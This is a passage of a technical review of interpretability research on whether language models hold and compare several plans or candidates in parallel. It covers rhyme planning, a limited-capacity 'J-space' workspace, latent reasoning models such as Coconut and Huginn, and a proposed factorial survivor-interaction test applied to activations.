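The clearest case of a language model representing two alternatives at once is still the carrot couplet that Lindsey and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, but the experiment did not show that the model had evaluated either word. Most later studies of how models use a planned word or rhyme have followed only one at a time.

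*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a second example from a Claude model. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the Jacobian lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, the line ended in "morning light." The word before the rhyme also changed, so the model had adjusted its wording to suit the planned ending. However, the researchers supplied "light" themselves, so this does not show that the model had considered it.

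*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, that representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to the word. Hanna and Ameisen require both for planning, because a model can represent a future word without writing a context that leads up to it.

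One study tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, which have between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" should write "an" first, although "a" is more common in English. The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest usually wrote "an" where it was correct. The study found features, or labelled parts of the activations, that stood for the planned word. Switching these features off made the models worse at producing "an", and amplifying the features fivefold made them much better at it.

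In a similar task, models had to write "is" or "are" before stating how many dogs were left in a story. Some of the smaller models could do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

The results were much weaker for rhyming couplets, which require planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for a couplet's rhyme sound at the end of its first line and boosted those for another sound. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is forward planning. Without any intervention, it produced a correct rhyme about 60 percent of the time. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without the intervention, then steered the models towards the new rhyme and had them finish each line. The models reached the new rhyme about equally often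 in both cases, so the words written under the intervention did not lead up to it any better.

These models seem to do most of their rhyming late. Near the end of the second line, the model retrieves the sound that ended the first line and picks a word that fits. A model that works this way could still compare several rhyme words, but it would be choosing the next word rather than comparing plans for the whole line.

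In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where in the text models hold information about the coming rhyme. They tested Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 at more than ten sizes, up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the rhyme word from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

Ma and Rui got a different result from patching, in which they replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with another rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme often, in up to 63 percent of the lines it wrote. In this model, the information the rhyme depends on moves from the last word of the first line to the line break at around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. Patching at the line break hardly changed the rhymes of the large Qwen and Llama models, but patching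 the last word of the first line did. The information was present at the line break in these models, but they did not use it there. These results come from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate in Gemma varied between 40 and 90 percent from pair to pair.

Neither method can show whether a model compares candidates. Ma and Rui trained their probes to predict the word the model went on to write, so the probes were not designed to reveal words the model had considered and rejected. The patching shows that the line break in Gemma carries a rhyme *sound*. If the first line ends in "fright", the sound fits "night", "light", "bite" and many other words. The model could choose among them at the line break, at the end of the second line or gradually in between.

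A harder version of the task with "a" and "an" might reveal more by using a description that fits two words with different articles, such as "accountant" and "bookkeeper" for a person who handles financial records. If both words were active before the model wrote the article, a researcher could strengthen or weaken each one separately and see whether the choice of article changed accordingly. If it did, that would show that the two words compete, but not that the model had compared the consequences of choosing each.

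### A workspace with limited room

The Claude workspace paper raises the possibility that language models can hold only a few thoughts of a certain kind at once. It draws on global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of human consciousness. According to this theory, many specialised systems in the brain work unconsciously and in parallel. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which all of these systems can read but which has very little room.

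The researchers looked for something similar in Claude with the Jacobian lens, which assigns each word or word piece a direction in the activations. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at any one point, and they make up the part of the activations that the researchers call the J-space. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations and has most of its effect between about 38 and 92 percent of the way through the network.

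Multi-step reasoning depends heavily on this small part. For example, to answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model must first identify the animal as a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70 percent of two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Removing the most active J-space directions from a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on such questions almost to zero but barely affected simpler tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative.

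If a model compares plans in the J-space, the capacity of that space would limit how many it can compare. The researchers measured this capacity by giving the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, about six of those it had read were present at any time across all the layers in the workspace range, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few words, including words the model had not read yet. The model was apparently representing the category rather than remembering 80 separate items.

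These numbers suggest a model could hold a few unrelated plans at once, but mostly at different layers. If evaluating plans works the same way, two unrelated plans would share fewer layers than the total of six suggests, and the processing would look more serial. But the model only had to read these lists, and holding a word is much easier than working out what follows from a plan. The lens also detects only single tokens, and a plan may need several words.

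Another experiment gave the model two things to do silently while it copied an unrelated sentence. In one version, it had to think about citrus fruits and farm animals. In the other, it had to think about one topic, such as citrus fruits, and work out 3² − 2. The researchers checked how often both kinds of content were strongly present at the same token, and compared this with what they would expect if the two tasks did not affect each other:

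| The two silent tasks | Both present at a token | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two topics | 46% | 53% |
| One topic and a sum | 9% | 29% |

(The percentages cover only tokens where one of the two was present.) The two topics appeared at the same tokens almost as often as expected, but the topic and the answer to the sum mostly appeared at different tokens. Competition also reduced how often the sum's answer appeared anywhere in the response, from 95 percent of trials when the sum was the only silent task to 72 percent.

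This is some of the best evidence that a language model does certain kinds of silent work in turn. Because the researchers looked for both contents at the same token, averaging could not have made them falsely appear to share tokens. But only one of the tasks required a calculation. Comparing two plans would require two, so a closer test would give the model two sums at once and check whether their intermediate results appear at the same tokens and layers.

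### Is there a one-at-a-time limit?

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain-based version of global workspace theory, discussed these results with Anthropic's researchers while the work was under way. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe the human workspace as a bottleneck that can attend to only one representation at a time. When people deal with two things in quick succession, the first can delay their awareness of the second by hundreds of milliseconds.

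The J-space has 25 active directions, which seems to give it far more room than this, and more than the three or four items that most estimates allow for human working memory. Dehaene and Naccache suspect the figure is too high, because many of the active words may describe the same thing. "Whale", "ocean" and "swimming" could all be parts of one thought. They suggest the contents may be best understood as a single state of mind instead of dozens of separate ideas. The list experiment, which the researchers added after the first draft of the commentary, supports a lower figure.

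Dehaene and Naccache also wanted to know whether information enters the J-space all at once. In people, an image shown at the threshold of awareness tends to reach consciousness either fully or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache proposed showing a model images of varying contrast and checking whether its J-space switches on abruptly. Anthropic's researchers ran a related test with words, replacing the name of a country in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' input vectors. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about 38 percent of the way through the network, the activations were usually close to what one of the two countries alone would produce.

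The researchers checked individual sentences as well as averages. With the most ambiguous mixtures, the average lay halfway between the two countries, but in the middle and later layers most individual sentences were close to one country or the other.

This shows that the model settles on one interpretation of an unclear word. A sentence about a woman who has always wanted to visit some country needs only one country, so there is little reason to keep both interpretations. Choosing between plans is different, because there is a reason to keep both plans until the model has compared them. The two-topic experiment shows that the model can keep track of two things at once when instructed to.

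Dehaene and Naccache had predicted that holding two concepts at once would cause interference, as it does in people. In the model, holding two topics caused almost no loss, while adding a sum caused a moderate one. They conclude that the J-space has limited capacity, but that it is unclear if its limits resemble those of the human workspace. They also note that its contents can change from layer to layer, so successive layers could play the role that successive moments play in the brain. A model might therefore consider several plans in sequence within a single forward pass, even if each layer could hold only one.

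The capacity limit may not apply to all of a model's processing. The Claude paper found that the model uses a great deal of information without going through the J-space. For instance, it can track the length of a line and break it in the right place, but a count appears in the J-space only when a question calls for one. Similarly, people's conscious processing is limited to one thing at a time, while many unconscious processes run in parallel. If a model has made a certain kind of choice often enough in training, it might compare the options outside the J-space, where we couldn't infer their number from the capacity limit or see it with the Jacobian lens.

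## Do models that reason in hidden states follow several paths at once?

Some experimental language models, called latent reasoning models, do part of their reasoning without writing tokens. They feed a hidden state from one forward pass into the next. A written token commits the model to one word, but a hidden state is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so it might carry several candidates into the next pass.

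The best-known design is Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. An ordinary model uses its last hidden state to pick a token, then looks up the input vector for that token. Coconut skips both steps and uses the hidden state itself, called a continuous thought, as the next input vector. After a fixed number of thoughts, the model returns to text and answers. Each thought adds a full forward pass between readable outputs, which increases the model's opaque serial depth.

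Coconut learns from written solutions. It first learns to write out every step. The researchers then replace the first step with a thought, later the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remain. They give the model feedback only on the text that follows the thoughts.

The main test of search in the Coconut paper, ProsQA, uses made-up categories. The model reads statements such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus" and must choose which of two categories Alex belongs to. The statements form a graph in which the categories are nodes, and only one of the two answers can be reached from Alex. Guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 77.5 percent when it wrote out its reasoning and 97.0 percent with Coconut.

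### Signs of breadth-first search

Hao and colleagues made Coconut stop after one or two thoughts and write the remaining steps, then measured the probability of each category being the first it would write. In one puzzle, four categories were one step from Alex. After one thought, the model gave the highest probability, 33 percent, to "lempus". After two thoughts, it gave 87 percent to "rorpus", which can be reached through "grimpus" but not through "lempus", so the model had not simply continued from the category it first rated highest. Across the test puzzles, the probabilities were usually spread over several categories after the first thought and more concentrated after the second.

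The researchers compare this to breadth-first search, which explores every node one step from the start, then every node two steps away, and so on. An ordinary program visits the nodes at each distance one by one. Coconut would instead cover all the nodes at a given distance in a single pass, so its search would be parallel across branches but serial along each branch.

However, training alone might produce such a spread. After each thought, the model has to predict the next node of the correct solution. If it can't yet identify which branch leads to the answer, it predicts best by dividing the probability among the possible branches, whether or not it is exploring them.

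### One vector for every node reached

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer with only two layers can carry out this kind of search. In their construction, the thought after c steps is:

t(c) = (1/√|V(c)|) · Σ u(v)

V(c) is the set of nodes reachable within c steps, |V(c)| is the number of nodes in it, and the sum adds their vectors u(v). The node vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so the inner product of the thought and a node's vector is 1/√|V(c)| if the node is in the set and 0 if it is not.

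The first layer collects the start and end node of each statement in one place. In the second layer, the thought attends to every statement whose start node is already in the set and adds its end node to the set. The MLP then removes the small weights on other nodes and gives the remaining nodes equal weight.

Suppose Alex leads to A and B, A leads to C, and B leads to D. The first thought contains Alex, A and B, each with a weight of 0.58. The second contains all five nodes, each with a weight of 0.45. If the question is whether Alex is a C or an E, the model compares C's weight of 0.45 with E's weight of 0 and answers C.

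The number of continuous thoughts needed depends on the length of the paths, not on the number of branches. For a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its reasoning, the best method known needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether written reasoning must take more steps than continuous thoughts.

The vector also records which nodes the search has reached, but not how it reached them. The second thought contains C without indicating that the route went through A. To choose between A and B as a first step, the model would have to use its earlier thoughts as well or search backward from C. The construction therefore searches in parallel but doesn't compare plans.

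Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on puzzles of three or four steps, and it solved nearly all of them. At the first step, its attention score averaged 2.12 for statements that started from a node already reached and 0.04 for the others. By the fourth step, the averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while statements on the correct path scored 2.23. The trained model thus favoured the correct path, whereas the construction gives all reached nodes equal weight. (*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) uses the same task to study how training produces such vectors.)

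### Removing the thoughts

If a model uses its hidden-state thoughts to search, it should do worse without them. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested this on ProsQA in *The Illusion of Superposition?*. They used the Coconut method to fine-tune GPT-2, a model already trained on ordinary text. It scored 99.0 percent both with and without its thoughts. Three newer models lost at most one percentage point without theirs.

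The researchers also decoded the hidden states at each thought. The final answer ranked highest from the first thought onward, ahead of every intermediate node. In a model that wrote out its reasoning, the next node on the path ranked highest at each step until the end, when the answer did. The fine-tuned Coconut model therefore seems to find the answer while it reads the question and then carry it through the thoughts.

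By contrast, the accuracy of a two-layer model trained from scratch fell from 94.5 to 13.8 percent without the thoughts. Average accuracy over three training runs with different random seeds fell from 96.0 to 30.9 percent.

These scores are below the 50 percent that guessing between the two answers would give. Without its thoughts, the model must often have named a node that was not one of the two answers, or chosen the wrong answer more often than the right one. Part of the drop may therefore come from putting the model in a situation it was not trained for. But the model clearly relies on its thoughts in a way the fine-tuned models don't.

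Its thoughts also showed signs of several candidates. On average, the correct next node was strongest, but wrong nodes next to the path also had a substantial share. A model that represents only one node in each puzzle, and is sometimes wrong, could produce the same average. But the probabilities at each thought were more spread out than those of a comparable model that wrote its reasoning. This spread suggests that the model holds several candidates within a single puzzle, and it is the best evidence of parallel search in any of these models.

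The effect was weaker in deeper models. With eight layers, removing the thoughts reduced average accuracy only from 83.4 to 67.9 percent, and the final answer appeared early in the thoughts. A deeper network can do more of the computation while it processes the question. The effect was stronger in wider models. Two-layer models with 64 numbers per vector reached 64.9 percent and gained little from their thoughts, while those with 768 reached 96.7 percent and depended on them heavily. This fits the construction by Zhu and colleagues, in which a vector must be large enough to keep many nodes distinct.

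### What happens to a blend of words

Pretraining on ordinary text may explain part of the difference, because it teaches a network to settle on one next token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues examined this with Soft Thinking, a method that gives an existing model a blend of tokens as input without further training. If the model assigns a probability of 70 percent to "left" and 30 percent to "right", the next input is 0.7 times the vector for "left" plus 0.3 times the vector for "right".

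They applied Soft Thinking to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, as it solved mathematics problems. The spread of the model's predictions at each layer was almost the same as when it wrote ordinary tokens. Replacing a blend with its most likely token also hardly changed the hidden states. The average cosine similarity between the hidden states with and without the replacement was 0.996, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

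This is partly because most blends consisted almost entirely of one token. The researchers therefore also tested blends that gave 3, 10 or 15 tokens equal weight. By the middle layers, the hidden states were again close to those for the single most likely token. Claude had similarly settled on one country when researchers gave it a blend of two country names.

In another model, Pythia-1B, the final layer's predictions for equal blends of words became more concentrated as pretraining went on, while those of an untrained copy were spread out. But this evidence is only about words, and many of the alternatives in Soft Thinking were just different punctuation marks or prepositions. A model could fail to keep two words apart in one input vector and still compare two plans elsewhere in its activations.

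### The same pattern without feedback

Coconut's high score on ProsQA doesn't show that its thoughts do the searching, because the training schedule may be responsible. Hao and colleagues had already tested several variants in 2024, with these percentages of correct answers:

| GPT-2 trained with | ProsQA | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 77.5 | 42.9 |
| Answers only | 76.7 | 16.5 |
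| Coconut | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Coconut's schedule, with fixed pause tokens | 96.6 | 24.1 |
| Coconut's schedule, with no thoughts | 95.5 | 21.6 |
| Coconut without the gradual schedule | 76.1 | 14.4 |

On ProsQA, every version trained by gradually removing the written steps did well, even when nothing replaced them. The hidden-state thoughts made a larger difference in arithmetic.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) used the version with pause tokens as a control. It follows Coconut's schedule, but each thought position contains a learned token instead of a hidden state from the previous pass. Like filler tokens, these add width but no further passes. When the researchers decoded the probabilities of nodes at increasing distances from the start, the control showed the same search-like pattern as Coconut. The probabilities were at first spread over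 several nodes, then increasingly concentrated on nodes that led to the answer.

They also trained a Coconut model on a partly shuffled schedule. It still fed its hidden states back, but in GPT-2 the pattern reversed, and the model was most confident near the start of the path. The pattern therefore depends more on the training schedule than on feeding hidden states back.

Next, they removed the thoughts from each model and measured accuracy again:

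| GPT-2 model | ProsQA, with → without | Arithmetic, with → without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 |
| Coconut, shuffled schedule | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 |

CODI, another latent reasoning model, learns alongside a version that writes its reasoning, and training pushes the two towards the same hidden state at one key token. In the larger Llama-3.2-1B, Coconut's score again did not drop on ProsQA, but it fell from 33.2 to 12.1 percent in arithmetic.

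Aswal and colleagues also used activation patching, because a model could use its thoughts when they are present and find another way to the answer when they are missing. They ran the model on a different puzzle and copied in activations from the original one. On ProsQA, copying the activations at the question brought back much of the original answer, but copying those at the thoughts had no effect. Strongly amplifying certain directions in the thoughts could still change some answers, so the researchers describe the influence of thoughts as a matter of degree. But some directions were amplified up to 100 times, far beyond what the model would normally produce.

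Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, checked the role of training in another way, by training each model to answer directly, write out its reasoning or use continuous thoughts, so that all three methods benefited from the same data. In these models, Coconut's continuous thoughts gave no advantage over answering directly on ProsQA.

The controls show only that GPT-2 can search the graph without its continuous thoughts. It could still use its twelve layers to search in parallel while it processes the question, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge.

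### Arithmetic looks more serial

In arithmetic, where the thoughts often do matter, there is less evidence that models consider several candidates at once. Aswal and colleagues found that a thought rarely contained two or more different intermediate results in any of their models.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for complete solutions in the thoughts by checking whether the numbers in each step appeared before its result. They found correct solutions in up to 93 percent of the problems that a model answered correctly. In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of three crosswords and 5 minutes on each of eight sudokus, and the model has to find the total time. Coconut's first thought contained 3 and 10, and its second favoured 30. The numbers 5 and 8 appeared two thoughts later, followed by 40 and finally 70.

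The two multiplications don't depend on each other, so the model could have done them together, but the numbers for the second became prominent only after the result of the first did. This looks like serial processing, which the model probably learned from solutions written in that order. But this is a single example, and work on the second multiplication may have begun before its numbers were readable. The two products are also parts of one solution, so the example doesn't test whether the model follows alternative paths at once.

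### Are there three or four chains at once?

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*. They trained models to reason in blends of token vectors, where each blend stands for several tokens of a written solution. With two tokens per blend, Llama-3.2-1B solved 52.4 percent of a set of arithmetic problems in about 13 steps, compared with 49.4 percent using about 70 written tokens.

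To find out whether the blends combine several solutions, the researchers had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to each problem. They then measured how much probability the model's blends gave to the tokens of each solution, and converted the results into shares P that add up to 1. The effective number of solutions is:

N = exp(−Σ P · log P)

N is 1 if one solution has the whole share and 4 if four solutions have equal shares. The models' N averaged between 3 and 4, well above the 1.7 that the researchers took as evidence of parallel reasoning.

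However, different solutions to the same problem share many numbers. Suppose a model follows only one of four solutions and gives that solution's tokens 90 percent of the probability at every step. If each of the other three has enough tokens in common with it to receive 45 percent, the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and N is 3.8, so the model would appear to follow almost four solutions at once.

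The formula also compares the solutions only with one another. If a model gave no probability to any of them, their shares would be equal and N would reach its maximum. A control, such as a model that writes out one solution at a time, could show how much of the score comes from these effects, but Deng and colleagues don't report one. The measure therefore shows that the blends are compatible with several solutions, but doesn't show that the model pursues them all.

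### How Huginn changes its mind

Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters, runs the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. Because its developers trained it with varying numbers of repetitions, its output layers can convert the hidden state into an answer after any repetition. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) used this to follow the model's answers to 260 four-choice questions over 30 repetitions.

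One question says that starfish aren't fish and asks how they are classified. At first, the four answers had similar probabilities. Then "fish" became the most probable, and later "echinoderm", the correct answer, overtook it. Cui and Ye describe this as exploration, then commitment, then backtracking. They count a backtrack when one answer leads for at least three repetitions, then another leads for at least three and is still ahead at the end.

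By this definition, Huginn backtracked in 32 percent of cases. In 72 percent of the backtracks, it switched away from the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, and in 52 percent it switched to the correct answer. Accuracy was 34 percent higher in cases with a backtrack than in the rest. Cui and Ye attribute the higher accuracy to backtracking, but they compared different cases and did not test what happens when the model is prevented from switching.

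Huginn's probabilities also took 54 percent more repetitions to settle when the wrong answers were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. Both parallel and serial systems can take longer over harder choices, so this doesn't indicate which kind Huginn is.

The model's probabilities suggest parallel processing at first, when all four answers are equally probable, and serial processing later, when one answer replaces another. But the probabilities may be equal at first only because the model has not started to evaluate the answers. As with Leela's changing top move in chess, the later switch could also come from a parallel process, in which "echinoderm" overtook "fish" once slower recall of biology had added enough evidence.

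The published curves also average over 25 random orders of the answers, so the equal probabilities at the start could come from runs that each favoured a single answer, as in the earlier example of plans X and Y.

Averaging could even create a backtrack. Suppose that Huginn settles on "fish" early in 10 of the 25 orders and never changes its mind. In the other 15, it remains undecided at 25 percent for each answer and later settles on "echinoderm". The average probabilities would be:

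| Answer | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| "Fish" | 55% | 40% |
| "Echinoderm" | 15% | 60% |

The average switches from one answer to the other even though no single run does. It is unclear whether Cui and Ye counted backtracks in single runs or in the averaged curves. Counts from single runs would show that the model does switch answers, but not whether it had been evaluating both all along.

### From a set of candidates to a search

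When researchers can decode several candidates from one hidden state in a single run, the network represents them at the same time. But the candidates may be a by-product of uncertainty and have no influence on the answer. Removing all the thoughts tests whether the model needs them, but it can't show what each candidate contributes.

The construction by Zhu and colleagues suggests a more precise test, in which researchers edit only one candidate. In the example with Alex, subtracting B's vector from the first thought should remove D from the second thought but leave C. Adding the vector of a node that Alex doesn't lead to should add the nodes beyond it. If both edits had these effects, the network would be using each candidate to find the next ones. The two-layer model trained from scratch would be a good model to test, because its answers depend on its thoughts.

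Even then, the network would only have searched for a node it can reach. To show that it compares plans, researchers would need a task in which several branches lead to goals of different value. If the network does compare plans, lowering the value of one branch's goal should weaken its preference for the first step on that branch without changing its estimates for the other branches.

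## How would a factorial test be run on a model's activations?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an analysis of a language model's activations with systems factorial technology (SFT). Researchers already have most of the parts for one, so we can propose a design and work out where it is likely to fail. (The layer numbers and probabilities in the examples are invented.)

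### Two-by-two tests without a time axis

Researchers who patch activations have begun to run two-by-two experiments, but they measure the network's output, not the layer at which it settles. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that names one person twice and another once. The right completion is the name that appears once. They replaced the outputs of attention heads with outputs from a different prompt, first one head or group at a time and then two together, and compared the effects on the right name's lead over the wrong one. One backup head added only 0.05 to this lead in the intact model, but 0.31 after they disabled the heads that normally copy the name. In 36 pairs where one head passes information to another, each head mattered less after they disabled the other.

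Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this second pattern a serial dependency, but they mean that one head needs another's output, not that the two run in sequence. Two plans can be evaluated one after the other without either evaluation needing the other's result. A contrast between output scores doesn't show when each evaluation ran.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates. An AND gate resembles waiting for both processes to finish, an OR gate resembles responding to whichever finishes first, and an ADDER gate resembles pooling evidence from both. To tell the gates apart, they combine patching that damages inputs with patching that restores them. As *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains, damaging either input of an AND gate spoils its output, while restoring only one input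 in a damaged run doesn't repair it. With an OR gate, damaging only one input leaves the output intact, while restoring either input repairs it. But an AND gate gives the same patching results whether its inputs arrive in the same layer or ten layers apart.

Most patching studies change one component at a time and never run the condition in which both change. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) looked for a particular interaction in 185 runs, each on a pair of attention layers in one of three models. In 171 of the runs, the interaction was more than ten times as visible when they patched both layers as when they patched only one. A factorial test therefore has to include the condition in which both candidates are weakened.

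### A task with two routes

Suppose a prompt describes two routes through a building, each a chain of three rooms, and asks whether there is a way out. The analysis uses prompts in which both routes lead out, so the network can settle on "yes" as soon as it has followed one of them. Other prompts have one working route or none, which stops the network from always answering "yes". If the prompt keeps the same description but asks whether *both* routes lead out, the network has to follow both.

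Asking the network which route is better makes a poor first experiment, although it is closer to planning than the yes-or-no versions are. Evidence for route A would count against route B, so weakening A could make the network settle on B sooner. In the yes-or-no versions, weakening either route should only delay the answer.

Some of the material for a test on the looped model Huginn already exists. Cui and Ye prepared both plausible and obviously unrelated wrong answers for each question. Each question has three wrong answers, so a researcher could keep one fixed and switch each of the other two between plausible and unrelated, which gives four conditions. The two processes would be the rejection of those two answers.

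In Huginn, the outcome would be the number of loops before the answer settles. Cui and Ye treat the model's probabilities as settled once they have barely changed for three loops in a row. In an ordinary transformer, the outcome would be the solution layer. If the answer to a prompt never settled, that prompt would count as unresolved at every layer.

### One prompt in four versions

A standard network settles at the same layer every time it runs a given prompt, so the distribution has to come from many prompts, some with routes that are easier to follow than others.

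This determinism is also an advantage, because a network can process the same prompt with both routes intact, with only A weakened, with only B weakened and with both weakened, while everything else stays the same. A person is never in quite the same state on two trials. In the formal definition of selective influence that Zhang and colleagues used, the choice of prompt can serve as the random source that both processes share, and the researcher can hold it fixed.

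Suppose both evaluations can begin at layer 10 of a 40-layer network. Following route A takes 4 layers, or 10 if A is weakened, and following route B takes 6 layers, or 12 if B is weakened. A pooled network instead collects evidence from both routes until it has 24 units, and gains 2 units a layer from an intact route and 1 from a weakened one. The answer to this one prompt would settle at these layers:

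| System | Both weakened | Only A weakened | Only B weakened | Both intact | Contrast at each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, first to finish | 20 | 16 | 14 | 14 | +1 at layers 16–19 |
| Parallel, waits for both | 22 | 20 | 22 | 16 | −1 at layers 16–19 |
| Follows only route A | 20 | 20 | 14 | 14 | 0 throughout |
| Serial, follows both | 32 | 26 | 26 | 20 | −1 at layers 20–25, +1 at 26–31 |
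| Pooled | 22 | 18 | 18 | 16 | −1 at layers 16–17, +1 at 18–21 |

At each layer, the researcher gives each version a score of 1 if its answer has not yet settled and 0 if it has. The contrast is the "both weakened" score plus the "both intact" score, minus the scores of the other two versions.

The survivor interaction contrast (SIC) for a set of prompts is the average of these single-prompt contrasts. If some prompts produce a race and equally many make the network wait for both routes, the average may be close to zero, but the single-prompt contrasts still show both patterns. An ordinary race can only contribute 0 or +1, so even one −1 means that the network did not run an ordinary race on that prompt or that an assumption failed.

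### The contrast over many prompts

Now take one layer and many prompts. Suppose each route is still unresolved at that layer with probability 0.8 when weakened and 0.5 when intact, independently of the other. In a race, the answer is unresolved only if both routes are, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 when both are weakened. The full set of values is:

| System | Both weakened | Only one weakened | Both intact | SIC |
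|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, first to finish | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.09 |
| Parallel, waits for both | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.09 |
| One random route per prompt | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0 |

A serial search that stopped at the first working route would also produce the last row. On these prompts, it does the same thing as a network that follows one random route, because the search never gets to the other route. Prompts with only one working route can separate the two. A serial search that starts with a dead end goes on to the other route, whereas the network would stop there and wrongly answer "no" on about half of these prompts.

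The researcher can put error bars on the curve by drawing prompts at random thousands of times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the curve each time. Each draw has to keep the four versions of a prompt together. If many prompts share a template, the researcher should draw whole templates, since prompts from one template tend to give similar results.

Using each prompt in all four versions saves a lot of data. With different prompts in each condition, detecting the +0.09 with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level takes about 870 prompts per condition. With the same prompts throughout, each one contributes either 0 or +1 in a race, and about 80 are enough. (Both figures are for a single layer chosen in advance. Testing all 40 layers requires a stricter threshold.)

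If the network gets a prompt wrong in any of its four versions, all four have to be dropped. This doesn't bias the test for a race or for a parallel system that needs both processes to finish, because each remaining prompt still contributes either zero or a value with the right sign.

### Weakening a route without touching the other

The simplest way to weaken a route is to change its description, for example by misspelling the name of a room. A researcher can also blend the input vector for the name with a neutral vector, or find the direction in the activations that carries the evidence for route A and reduce the activations along it. The change must delay the answer without reversing it.

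Networks often undo the damage from corrupted inputs. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) corrupted the inputs of two small transformers trained only on clean number sequences, and of five larger language models. The models still answered many prompts correctly. To locate the recovery, Garg and Beck copied clean activations into the corrupted run. In the first layer of a ten-layer model, copying had about 20 times as much effect at the corrupted positions as at the uncorrupted ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, it had more effect at the uncorrupted positions.

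Some recovery would help a factorial test, because a network that needs extra layers to repair route A's description will finish following A later. But the spread to clean positions is a problem if some of those positions describe route B, because the repair of A might then draw on B or interfere with it.

Small changes to the activations are safer. Garg and Beck moved activations from their clean values toward their corrupted ones and checked whether the output changed in proportion. The change was nearly proportional at a quarter of the distance but far from proportional at the full distance, especially on prompts where recovery failed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues likewise found that interactions grew roughly in proportion to how far they moved a head's activations.

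### Self-repair

Networks also compensate for damage to their components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters while it recalled facts. In one example, when they disabled layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the answer. The model's developers did not use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the model had not learned to compensate that way.

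Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

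Self-repair can make a network that follows one route look like a parallel one. Suppose the network follows one random route per prompt, so the SIC would be zero without self-repair. As before, an intact route is unresolved at some layer with probability 0.5, and a weakened route is unresolved with probability 0.8 if the other is weakened too. But if the other route is intact, it compensates for part of the damage and lowers that probability to 0.7. The answer is then unresolved with probability 0.80 when both routes are weakened, 0.60 when only one is, and 0.50 when neither is. This gives an SIC of +0.10, almost the same as for the race.

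Even a simple rescaling step can link the two routes. Most transformers normalise the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it. Suppose the stream contained only two vectors at right angles, one of length 3 for the evidence about route A and one of length 4 for the evidence about route B. The stream's length would be 5, and the normalised values would be 0.6 and 0.8. Halving A's evidence shortens the stream to 4.27, so B's normalised value rises to 0.94 even though its original value is still 4. The effect is much smaller in a real network because the stream also carries a lot of other information. But Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 percent of the self-repair they measured.

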